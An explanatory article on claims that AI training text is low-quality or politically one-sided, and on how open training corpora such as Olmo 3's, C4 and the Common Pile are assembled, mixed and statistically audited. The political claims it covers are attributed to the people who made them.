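# What language models are trained on: claims of low-quality and one-sided text, and how training data is audited

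## What is claimed about AI training text, and what does training involve?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, though Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, also counts a piece of an image or a few milliseconds of video as a token. The model learns to make these predictions from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. For large models, the corpus contains trillions of tokens, many of them from web pages. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models that have also had further training. Developers choose the corpus and seldom publish it, and people on opposing political sides have become suspicious of what it contains.

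### The complaints

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, wrote that there is "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data (quoted in The Hans India, *Elon Musk Vows to "Rewrite Human Knowledge" Using Grok AI*). He proposed having the next Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then training on the result. Musk's "garbage" includes bias as well as mistakes. *'Too much garbage'* (Kumar, 2025) reports that he had also complained of an ideological "mind virus" in rival models and asked users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect statements that he considers true.

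Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticizes the quality of training text but doesn't discuss its politics. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining data is "total garbage", such as stock tickers, symbols and slop from the corners of the internet, and that anything like a newspaper article is very rare. He was giving his impression from looking at such data, not reporting a count. He also said that at scale the noise somehow washes out and leaves some signal, and that he does not know how this works.

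*The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), an opinion piece by Frank Filingeri in RealClearPolitics, makes the political complaint most plainly. Filingeri describes AI as a mirror of its training text, which he says comes mostly from mainstream news outlets, elite universities, corporate press releases and online encyclopedias. He argues that these institutions have moved for decades towards "a single progressive worldview", and that the software repeats what they say because it has nothing else to draw on. He gives no figure for how much of any corpus comes from such institutions, or for how far they agree with one another.

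At least one developer has made a similar claim. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that the leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics" and attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet", as quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Experts cited in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) suspected that Meta was courting the American right more than pursuing neutrality. Outsiders cannot easily check Meta's explanation. When asked for the five largest public datasets behind its model, Meta gave a general description, which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* scored zero.

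Vice President JD Vance makes a similar-sounding charge, but about the people who build the models rather than the training text. On 1 December 2026, he said that the creators of nearly every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics" and will embed that worldview in every answer (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). A reply from the left, Molloy's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), also focuses on developers. It says that Musk, whom Vance named as a possible exception, is the only one who has been caught embedding his worldview in a model's answers. Either claim about the companies could be right or wrong regardless of what the training text contains.

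An older critique of the text comes from the left. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru (2021) argued that web text over-represents people who already dominate, and that every stage of collection adds to the effect. Young people and residents of rich countries are more likely to have internet access. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8 and 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment pushes some groups off the big platforms, and if they start blogs instead, few sites link to those blogs, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filtering then removes more of their writing. Bender and Gebru concluded that white supremacist and misogynist views are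 more common in the English training text than in the population.

The Reddit and Wikipedia figures are counts of people, though, not of opinions in text, and a group of young men can link to pages by many kinds of writers. The two political critiques could also both be true, since a corpus could over-represent young men and sit to the left of the electorate.

### Four claims to test

Taken apart, the complaints come to four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

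1. Most of the text is poor. Musk and Karpathy both say this. A test needs a definition of "poor" and a count.
2. Most of the text shares one outlook. This is Filingeri's claim, and a test has to measure how far viewpoints vary as well as which way they tilt.
3. The text differs from some population that it ought to match. Bender and Gebru compare it with the general population; American voters, or everyone who reads English, would make a different yardstick and could give a different verdict.
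4. The text determines the model's answers. Filingeri assumes it and Meta asserted it. The best test changes the corpus, holds everything else fixed and looks at the answers.

None of these claims implies another. A corpus of spam is low-quality text with almost no political content, for example, and a carefully edited archive of one party's speeches can be one-sided with few spelling mistakes. The claim about answers can be false even when the others are true. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about sport and entertainment. Kumar reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and reversed it, so the answers changed and changed back for a reason other than the text on the web.

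### Lean and homogeneity

Filingeri's phrase "a single progressive worldview" conflates a corpus's lean, which is the direction of imbalance between left and right text, with its homogeneity, which is how little its viewpoints vary.

Political lean and homogeneity can be measured separately by scoring each political document from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The average score is the lean, and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, shows how mixed the corpus is. Sixty documents at −1 and forty at +1 have an average of −0.2 and a variance of 0.96. A hundred documents that all score −0.2 have the same average but a variance of zero. Only the second corpus is homogeneous, and it would give a model no right-wing documents to learn from. A hundred documents that all score zero would be homogeneous with no lean.

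Even a lopsided ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents cannot show that a corpus has one outlook. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from open training sets and found that most were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, but both were present.

### "Mainly" in which unit?

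Three of the four claims depend on words like "most" and "mainly", which mean little until someone specifies what is being counted. Suppose a developer has stored a thousand documents from three sources and decides to train on a third of the forum text, all of the news, and the books one and a half times over.

| Source (invented) | Documents | Tokens in each | Stored tokens | Tokens in training |
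|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 900 (90%) | 100 | 90,000 (30%) | 30,000 (10%) |
| News articles | 90 (9%) | 1,000 | 90,000 (30%) | 90,000 (30%) |
| Books | 10 (1%) | 12,000 | 120,000 (40%) | 180,000 (60%) |

Most documents in this corpus are forum posts, but no single source accounts for most of the stored tokens. The last column shows the mixture weights, which are the percentages of training tokens that come from each source. Most training tokens come from books, although books are only 1% of the documents.

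Real corpora show the same pattern, less dramatically. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 97 per cent of the documents in the stored pool, 87 per cent of its tokens and 76 per cent of the tokens in the training mixture. The share of academic PDFs rises, from 1 per cent of documents to 10 per cent of stored tokens and nearly 14 per cent of the mixture. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, counted as a separate source, supply 0.04 per cent of the mixture, although the web pages may well include copies of encyclopedia articles.

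Karpathy's remark was about a random document. If junk pages are shorter than good ones, junk makes up a smaller share of the tokens than of the documents. Its share is smaller still if the developer repeats the good pages during training.

### From web page to trained model

Olmo 3 is also a convenient case for following the whole process, because its developers report how much text survived each step.

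Collecting the text begins with a crawler, a program that visits a page, saves it and follows its links to others. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, publishes what its crawler saves. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its releases, up to the end of 2024. These held 252.6 billion documents, and many pages appeared several times because successive crawls had revisited them.

A saved web page is mostly code, with menus and notices around the main text, so the next step is to extract that text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but it still contains menus and boilerplate. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, cites this as the reason for extracting the text from the raw pages instead.

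Simple rules then removed pages from the Olmo pool if their addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, if they were too short or too long, or if they were full of symbols or repeated lines. A language detector removed pages that weren't in English. These steps cut the pool by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents. That percentage includes pages removed because they were in other languages, such as Spanish or Chinese, so it doesn't measure how much of the web is junk.

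The next step was deduplication. Exact copies made up 67 per cent of the remaining documents, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article on several sites under different headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the pool, which made up 14 per cent of the text by size. This left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4 per cent of those in the crawl. Deduplication can unintentionally shift the balance of outlooks in the text. If three hundred sites carry the same news agency story, it reduces the three hundred copies in the raw crawl to one.

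A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team had trained this small model to recognise text resembling instruction-and-answer data, chat logs and plain-language explanations. "Quality" in a corpus means likeness to something a developer picked. The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score, which gave 480 bins to draw from.

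Projects run these steps in different orders. *Mangosteen* (2025), which adapts the Allen Institute's earlier pipeline to Thai, lists language identification, quality filters, deduplication and content filters, while *MoganBert-TR* leaves deduplication until last. This makes removal rates hard to compare across projects, because every copy of a bad page is counted if a filter runs before deduplication, but only one is counted if it runs afterwards.

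After filtering, developers decide how much text from each bin to use for training, a step called mixing. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions. They used the results to fit equations that predict the score of any mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often text could repeat. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. The team also repeated the best pages within a topic. In one example, it dropped the bottom 40 per cent of the text and used the top 5 per cent seven times. The team made these choices to improve test scores, so any change in the text's political balance was a by-product.

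Then comes pretraining, which for Olmo 3 ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that really came next more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the average penalty over the whole run is

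$L = \sum_s w_s L_s$

where $w_s$ is the mixture weight of source $s$ and $L_s$ is the average penalty on text from that source. The formula shows why mixture weights are the figures to ask a developer for. Doubling a source's weight doubles its part in the sum, however many pages sit in storage. It does not follow that a source with 10 per cent of the weight shapes 10 per cent of the answers, because text that the model already predicts well has little left to teach it.

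After pretraining, the model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller, more carefully selected dataset, which for Olmo 3 contains 100 billion tokens. About 58 per cent of those tokens are labelled synthetic, meaning that models wrote or reworked the text, which is mostly mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Only 27.5 per cent come from web pages. Another short stage then trains the model to handle long documents, and the result is the base model.

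Post-training turns the base model into the assistant that chatbot users interact with. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it favours the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Developers choose the examples, preferences and rewards, so Vance's charge applies mainly to post-training, and counting web pages cannot settle it.

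## How is the content of an open training corpus measured?

When a developer publishes a corpus, anyone with enough disk space can study it, though not by reading it. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 18,000 years, without sleep, to get through the 9.7 billion web pages left after deduplication for Olmo 3. Auditors count, search, sample and classify instead, and people read a few hundred or a few thousand documents to check the results. (Secret corpora need other methods, which work backwards from the model.)

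### Counting web addresses

Many corpora store each page's address next to its text, so the easiest audit is to count how much text comes from each website. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this for five corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*, counting both documents and tokens. In C4, an early filtered web corpus from Google, the New York Times supplied the most documents, but Google's patent site supplied the most tokens. Neither site's share reached 0.05 per cent.

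With shares that small, a list of the top sites covers very little of the corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted the sites in a 200-billion-token corpus filtered from Common Crawl. About 18,500 sites had more than a thousand documents each, and another 14.7 million had fewer. Nobody has rated most of those sites for quality or politics. Even a familiar address gives only a rough idea of what a page contains, since newspapers also publish recipes and football scores.

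### Counting and searching the text

*What's In My Big Data?* was the first audit to run the same broad set of measurements over many large corpora. It covers sixteen analyses and ten corpora, which total more than 35 terabytes. A program splits each corpus into pieces, counts something in each piece and adds up the results. Some lists, such as every ten-word sequence in a corpus, are too long for a computer's memory, so the program stores a short numerical code in place of each sequence. This causes small errors when two sequences share a code. A separate search index records which documents contain which words.

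Counts over a whole corpus can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Elazar and colleagues plotted document lengths, expecting a smooth curve, and found that nearly 1 per cent of the documents in the Pile, an early open corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long. These documents were machine-written mathematics exercises that had been cut to that length.

Even an exact count can be misleading if the search pattern matches the wrong text or misses some of the right text. To count phone numbers, the team searched for digits in the usual American arrangement and then, for most of the corpora, checked 100 matches by hand. In RedPajama, a general corpus, 94 of the 100 were phone numbers. In the Stack, a corpus of computer code, only 9 were, because long strings of digits in code usually mean something else. The team multiplied each raw count by the share of checked matches that were phone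 numbers, which cut the Stack's total from 505 million to 45 million. This corrects for false matches but not for phone numbers written in other ways, and the team did not estimate how many the search had missed.

Later tools made searching much faster. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built theirs on a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Take the seven words "the tax cut and the tax rise". Start a reading at each word, run it to the end, and sort the seven readings alphabetically:

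| Place in list | Starts at word | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the tax rise |
| 2 | 3 | cut and the tax rise |
| 3 | 7 | rise |
| 4 | 2 | tax cut and the tax rise |
| 5 | 6 | tax rise |
| 6 | 1 | the tax cut and the tax rise |
| 7 | 5 | the tax rise |

The computer keeps the text and the middle column. All the readings that begin with "the tax" sit together, in places 6 and 7, so the phrase occurs twice. To find such a block, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the program finds the start of the block in about forty steps and its end in about forty more. Infini-gram does this in under 20 milliseconds on average, for a phrase of any length. Its index takes 3.5 times as much space as the tokenised text alone.

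In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) accepted slower searches in exchange for a smaller index. Their index compresses the text and keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list, and the program works out the missing entries as needed during a search. The index is 44 per cent of the size of the corpus. The team indexed 46 terabytes, including three complete Common Crawl releases from early 2025, so the public can now search a recent raw crawl as well as filtered corpora. Short searches take up to 0.4 seconds. The team estimated that one large machine would need 1,200 days to index all of Common Crawl.

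*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a model's answer and finds the longest stretches of it that occur word for word anywhere in the model's training data. For the largest Olmo 2 model, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data. The tool keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, given how common their words are, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. The process takes 4.5 seconds for an average answer. The developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may have thousands of sources, and the model could have produced it without any particular one.

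Word-for-word matching also fails when the words change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code whose variables had been renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point scale measuring how high the true source ranked. People often paraphrase political arguments, so exact search is a poor way to count them. It also can't show what a writer thinks of a phrase. A search for "death tax" finds text by opponents of inheritance tax and articles about why opponents use the term.

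### Drawing a sample

Measuring anything that depends on meaning requires a person or a model to read whole documents, which costs too much to do for every document in most corpora. Auditors therefore draw a uniform sample, in which every document has the same chance of selection. Taking only the first files can skew the sample, because developers often store text from one source together.

Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the corpus and works even if nobody knows how many documents there are. For a sample of $n$ documents:

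1. Keep the first $n$ documents, in numbered places from 1 to $n$.
2. When document number $k$ arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to $k$.
3. If the number is $n$ or less, put the new document in that place and throw out the old one. Otherwise skip the new document.
4. Carry on to the end of the corpus.

Late documents are less likely to get in, but early ones have to survive more replacements, and the two effects cancel exactly. Document $k$ enters with probability $n/k$. The next arrival takes its place with probability $1/(k+1)$, so it survives with probability $k/(k+1)$, and so on to the last document, number $N$. The chance of being in the final sample is

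$\frac{n}{k} \times \frac{k}{k+1} \times \frac{k+1}{k+2} \times \cdots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{n}{N}$

which is the same for every document.

A sample like this estimates shares of documents, so an auditor who wants shares of tokens has to weight each document by its length. The sample also represents only the documents it was drawn from. Ceron and colleagues excluded the collections of code and mathematics before sampling and removed non-English documents afterwards, so their percentages describe only the English prose in the corpus.

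If a share $p$ of the corpus has some property, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ documents is

$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

and the 95 per cent margin is about twice that. For a share of 4 per cent and a sample of 500,000, the margin is about 0.05 percentage points. With 2,000 documents it would be about 0.9 points. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. For large samples, then, the luck of the draw is a negligible problem. Mislabelling is a serious one.

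### Classifying documents

The simplest classifier is a list of words. Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language with both a word list and a small trained classifier. In C4, the list flagged 0.01 per cent of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75 per cent. C4's creators had already removed pages containing words on a similar list, so the lower figure mostly shows that their filter worked. The word list also ranked a collection of academic papers among the most toxic of the ten corpora. The classifier-based measure counts a document as toxic if any one sentence looks toxic, which makes long documents more likely to be flagged.

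Large language models classify pages more accurately, but running one over billions of pages is too expensive. The usual solution is distillation, in which a large model labels a small part of the corpus and a much smaller model is trained to reproduce those labels. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer this way. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or personal blog, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 use the definitions to label pages. A smaller version of Llama labelled a million pages, and the largest version labelled 100,000. The team trained two small classifiers on these labels and ran them over the 200-billion-token corpus.

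On test pages, the topic classifier matched the largest Llama model's label 93.5 per cent of the time overall and 87.1 per cent of the time on its worst topic. The format classifier matched it 91.8 per cent of the time overall and 80.5 per cent on its worst format. These figures exclude pages where Llama's confidence was low, which made up 14 per cent of pages for topic and 21 per cent for format. They also measure agreement with Llama rather than with a human reader.

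WebOrganizer put 7.9 per cent of the corpus under politics, a figure that depends on how the categories are defined. Social issues, election campaigns and protests count as politics, while law enforcement falls under crime and law, and health insurance under finance and business. An article about police funding could be labelled either politics or crime and law. The label also doesn't indicate whether a page takes a side, or which side it takes.

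*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the American company Essential AI, labelled all 23.6 billion documents in its corpus rather than a sample. Each has labels in twelve categories, including subject, type of page, reading level and technical correctness. A large open model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled about 100 million pages. A model one-sixtieth of its size, trained on a sample of those, labelled the rest in about 90,000 hours of processor time. Anyone can now select, say, all the medical pages with a short database query. To test how much such a query misses, the company listed 42 websites that people had judged to be almost entirely mathematical. Qwen's subject labels picked out 98 per cent of the pages from them, but a proof on a personal blog might be harder to identify than a page on a dedicated mathematics site.

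### Human labels and Cohen's kappa

Someone has to decide what the right label is, and people disagree too, especially about politics. Raw agreement makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators label documents at random, each using "neutral" 94 per cent of the time and "left" and "right" 3 per cent each. They will agree on 88.5 per cent of documents without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

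$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$

$P_o$ is the share of documents on which the annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same two annotators agree on 92 per cent of the documents, their kappa is only 0.30.

Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents for stance on eight policy issues. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.655, but it ranged from 0.483 for restrictive financial policy to 0.887 for environmental protection. If two careful readers can't agree on what a document supports, a classifier's score against their labels doesn't mean much. An audit that covers several issues should report kappa for each one.

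Essential AI used a variant of kappa to compare Qwen's labels with those of two other models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a random set of about 2,000 pages, the score was 0.88 for broad subject, 0.64 for the narrowest subject categories and 0.52 for technical correctness. The company describes GPT-4o and Claude as "gold" annotators, but no person labelled these pages. Models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, as may human annotators with the same politics, and a shared mistake counts as agreement.

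### How errors can create a lean

Here is an invented corpus with no lean at all: 3 per cent of its documents are left-leaning, 3 per cent are right-leaning and 94 per cent are neutral. A classifier finds 60 per cent of the left documents and 75 per cent of the right ones, and labels the rest of them neutral. It also mislabels 2 per cent of neutral documents as left and 0.5 per cent as right. For every 100,000 documents, the results look like this:

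| True label (invented) | Labelled left | Labelled right | Labelled neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Right | 0 | 2,250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Neutral | 1,880 | 470 | 91,650 | 94,000 |
| Total | 3,680 | 2,720 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

The audit reports 3.68 per cent left and 2.72 per cent right, a ratio of 1.35, even though the corpus is balanced. More than half of the documents labelled left are neutral. A bigger sample doesn't correct this error. With 500,000 documents, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.32 to 1.38, which is narrow but excludes the true ratio of 1. Ceron and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the documents 10,000 times, which accounts for random variation in the sample but not for any labelling errors.

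The two recall figures in the example are close to the real ones for the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used, which found 59 per cent of left-leaning and 75 per cent of right-leaning American news articles. They point out that missing more of the left documents could make their count of left text too low. That is true if the classifier makes no other errors. In the example, it misses more of the left documents and still overstates the amount of left text, because there are so many neutral documents that a small error rate on them outweighs a large one elsewhere. A reader therefore can't tell from recall alone whether the result is too high or too low. The example's error rates for neutral documents are invented, so it is not evidence that the published ratios are wrong.

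A classifier can look more accurate on a test set than in the corpus if the two contain different proportions of left, right and neutral documents. If the invented classifier were tested on equal numbers of each, 97 per cent of its "left" labels would be correct, compared with only 49 per cent in the corpus. Error rates measured on news also don't apply to the web. The published precision and recall imply that the real classifier labelled about 8 per cent of the news articles that weren't left-leaning as left. At that rate, it would have labelled more than 7 per cent of a typical web corpus left, but it labelled less than 5 per cent of every pretraining corpus left. It must therefore make fewer such errors on ordinary web pages, but the news test can't be used to work out how many fewer.

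### Correcting the counts

The remedy is to have people label a random sample from the corpus itself and compare their labels with the classifier's. The resulting table of true labels against assigned ones is a confusion matrix. Its rates turn the reported shares into equations. If $L$ and $R$ are the true shares of left and right documents, the example gives

$0.60L + 0.02(1 - L - R) = 0.0368$

$0.75R + 0.005(1 - L - R) = 0.0272$

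The only solution is $L = R = 0.03$, so the lean disappears. With more categories, you do the same calculation by multiplying the reported shares by the inverse of the matrix.

The classifier's error rates are estimates. A random sample of 2,000 documents would contain only about 60 left-leaning ones, too few to estimate the classifier's recall precisely, and a small mistake in the error rate for neutral documents changes the corrected left share a lot. That share would be 3 per cent, give or take about 1.2 points. This margin is more than twenty times the 0.05 points calculated from the sample of 500,000.

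A better use of the same 2,000 human labels is to check 200 documents that the classifier labelled left, 200 that it labelled right and 1,600 that it labelled neutral, and measure what share of each group is really left-leaning. In the example, those shares would be about 48.9 per cent, zero and 1.3 per cent. Multiplying each share by its group's fraction of the corpus and adding the results again gives 3 per cent, now with a margin of about 0.6 points. This method extends the phone-number correction by also looking for true cases among the documents that the classifier did not flag. The shares apply only to the corpus they came from, as the gap between RedPajama and the Stack shows.

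### Labelling by outlet or by article

Instead of using classifiers, an auditor can rate news organisations as left or right and give every page the rating of its website. This takes little work, is easy to repeat, and covers all the pages from rated sites, so there is no sampling error. But it leaves out blogs, forums and the millions of small sites that nobody has rated. It also counts everything in a left-leaning paper as left-leaning text, including weather forecasts and columns by conservatives.

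To test their classifier, Ceron and colleagues used 4,434 individually labelled articles from 94 popular American news sites, because other collections infer an article's politics from its publisher. Individual labels avoid the mistakes this inference causes, but they can miss bias in which stories an outlet chooses to cover. For example, a newspaper could report every scandal in one party and none in the other, even if each article is perfectly neutral. A rating of the whole outlet may detect that bias.

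Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by outlet in three of their corpora and found an imbalance in the same direction as their classifier had. Because the two methods are prone to different errors, this agreement makes it less likely that the direction was an error of the classifier. It does little to confirm the size of the imbalance, because news is only part of each corpus and both methods rely on somebody's judgment of where the centre lies.

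### A checklist for reading an audit

1. Which text did the auditors examine: the raw crawl, the filtered corpus or the training mixture? What did they leave out first?
2. Do the percentages refer to documents or tokens?
3. Did every document have the same chance of selection?
4. What does each category include? For political text, find out where centrist and non-political documents went.
5. Who supplied the "correct" labels, people or another model, and what was kappa for each category?
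6. Did the auditors test the classifier on documents from this corpus, including plenty of neutral ones?
7. Does the margin of error allow for mislabelling, or only for sampling?
8. Has anyone repeated the measurement with a method that has different weaknesses?
9. Can outsiders read the labelled documents? *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, recommends looking at individual examples as well as overall statistics. Twenty documents labelled "left" are often enough to reveal that a classifier is picking up something else.

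## Which sources supply the text?

Web pages supply most of the text in most open training corpora, and nearly all of those pages come from Common Crawl. Developers differ in what they add to the web pages and in how often they repeat the added text.

### Early corpora

C4 consists entirely of web pages from the April 2019 Common Crawl release. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, down from 1.4 trillion tokens of English text before cleaning. The 25 largest sources by tokens included Google's patent site, Wikipedia, the New York Times, Al Jazeera, several publishers of scientific journals and the document-sharing site Scribd. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so many of those are probably machine translations.

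In 2023 the Washington Post published a ranking of the websites in C4, a Google corpus, under a headline that mentioned ChatGPT. The models known to have trained on C4 include Google's T5 and Meta's first Llama, but not ChatGPT. Two of the Post's journalists describe their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They had planned to sort the 1,000 largest sites by hand, but found that these held only 8 per cent of the tokens. They then obtained the full list of 15.7 million sites. An analytics firm could categorise about 10 million of them, and many of the rest had gone offline.

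The Pile instead combined 22 sources, including scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed Central. Later developers mostly used both methods, supplementing a large filtered web crawl with smaller specialised collections. The datasheet in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used web corpus from the company Hugging Face, advises users to add code and a cleaner copy of Wikipedia.

### A recent mixture

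The table gives the number of tokens that Olmo 3 trained on, as Ettinger and colleagues report it. "Average passes" is the number of tokens trained on divided by the number in storage, so a figure below 1 means the developers left out some of the text.

| Kind of text | Pretraining (5.93 trillion tokens) | Average passes in pretraining | Mid-training (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 | 27.5% |
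| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 3.0 | 10.0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | 4.5 | none |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | 2.4 | none |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 | none, except rewritten |
| Books, as a separate source | none | – | none |
| Forums, as a separate source | none | – | none, except rewritten |
| Synthetic text | none | – | 57.5% |

Common Crawl also supplies the mathematical pages, which brings its share to nearly 79 per cent of the pretraining data. The Allen Institute's own crawler collected 238 million academic PDFs, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The web pages also include kinds of text that have no row of their own, such as forum threads, extracts from books and, by now, text that other models wrote.

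Other open mixtures are also mostly web text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the first-stage data of several models. In Marin, an open model from Stanford, general web text makes up 92.6 per cent, code 6.1 per cent and mathematics 1.3 per cent. In Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the shares are 79.8, 12 and 3 per cent. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.71 trillion tokens of web pages out of about 3.9 trillion for the previous Olmo, a share closer to Marin's.

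Developers can change these shares a lot by repeating some sources and using only part of others. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first corpus that the Allen Institute released, which was 83.5 per cent web text, 13.8 per cent code, 2.5 per cent reference text and 0.2 per cent books. In one test mixture, the developers used the reference text and books twice but only 17 per cent of the web text and 8 per cent of the code, which raised the share of reference text to 24.2 per cent.

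### Wikipedia, news and universities

Wikipedia's share is tiny mainly because Wikipedia is small. The Olmo 3 team stored 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks and used about two thirds of them in pretraining. Even if the team had repeated all of them seven times, the most it allowed for any web text, they would have made up less than half a per cent of pretraining. Mid-training then added 3 billion tokens of model-generated questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, or 3 per cent of that stage.

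News is harder to measure because none of these mixtures lists it separately. The 1,000 largest sites in C4 together hold 8 per cent of its tokens, which sets a rough upper limit on the share from the largest newspapers. That 8 per cent also includes Wikipedia, the patent sites and the journal publishers. The limit does not cover small local papers or copies of agency stories on other sites.

Big news sites and Wikipedia supply a small minority of the text in C4, which is a problem for Filingeri's claim that training text comes mostly from a few kinds of big institution. His claim does better on universities, because academic papers make up 14.5 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, though .edu addresses, which mostly belong to American universities and colleges, account for less than 1 per cent of the pages in this year's Common Crawl. Nobody seems to have counted corporate press releases,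 which he also named. These figures measure only where text comes from, so finding out whether the millions of smaller sites share the outlook of the big institutions requires reading what those sites publish.

### What a corpus without the ordinary web looks like

Some developers use only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. Filingeri's description fits their corpora better, because much of that text comes from institutions.

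*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) draws 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources of openly licensed or public-domain text. These include American government documents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, research papers, textbooks, code, and books whose copyright has expired. Patents are the second-largest source. The team also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos and searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with an open licence. Because a licence notice on a page may cover only a photograph, they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those whose whole content was openly licensed.

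The team then trained small models on equal amounts of text from several corpora. The Common Pile model beat those trained on other openly licensed collections, and it beat the FineWeb model on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. It did much worse than the FineWeb model on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their corpus lacked relevant text, and point out that it contains few personal blogs or tutorials and little about hobbies or sport. If they are right, the model needed kinds of text that come from the ordinary web rather than from institutions.

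Because text was scarce, the team also had to repeat it more. For a training run of a trillion tokens, it set its smaller sources to repeat six times. When it doubled the run by going through the same mixture again, some sources reached 16 passes.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is larger, at about 2 trillion tokens, and much less of it is in English. One of its six collections, made up of government, legal and financial documents, supplies about a fifth of the tokens. Another consists of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. When the team compared the corpus's sources with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, fewer than 2 per cent of the pages overlapped.

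### Languages and countries

Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. The organisation counts pages by the last part of the web address, which often indicates a country, but it doesn't know where the writers live. The 2026 column covers releases up to March.

| Ending of the web address | Share of pages, 2014 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.5% | 45.0% |
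| European countries | 5.0% | 29.7% |
| Asian countries | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| .org | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| South American countries | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| North American countries | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Countries in Oceania | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| .edu | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| African countries | 0.2% | 0.6% |

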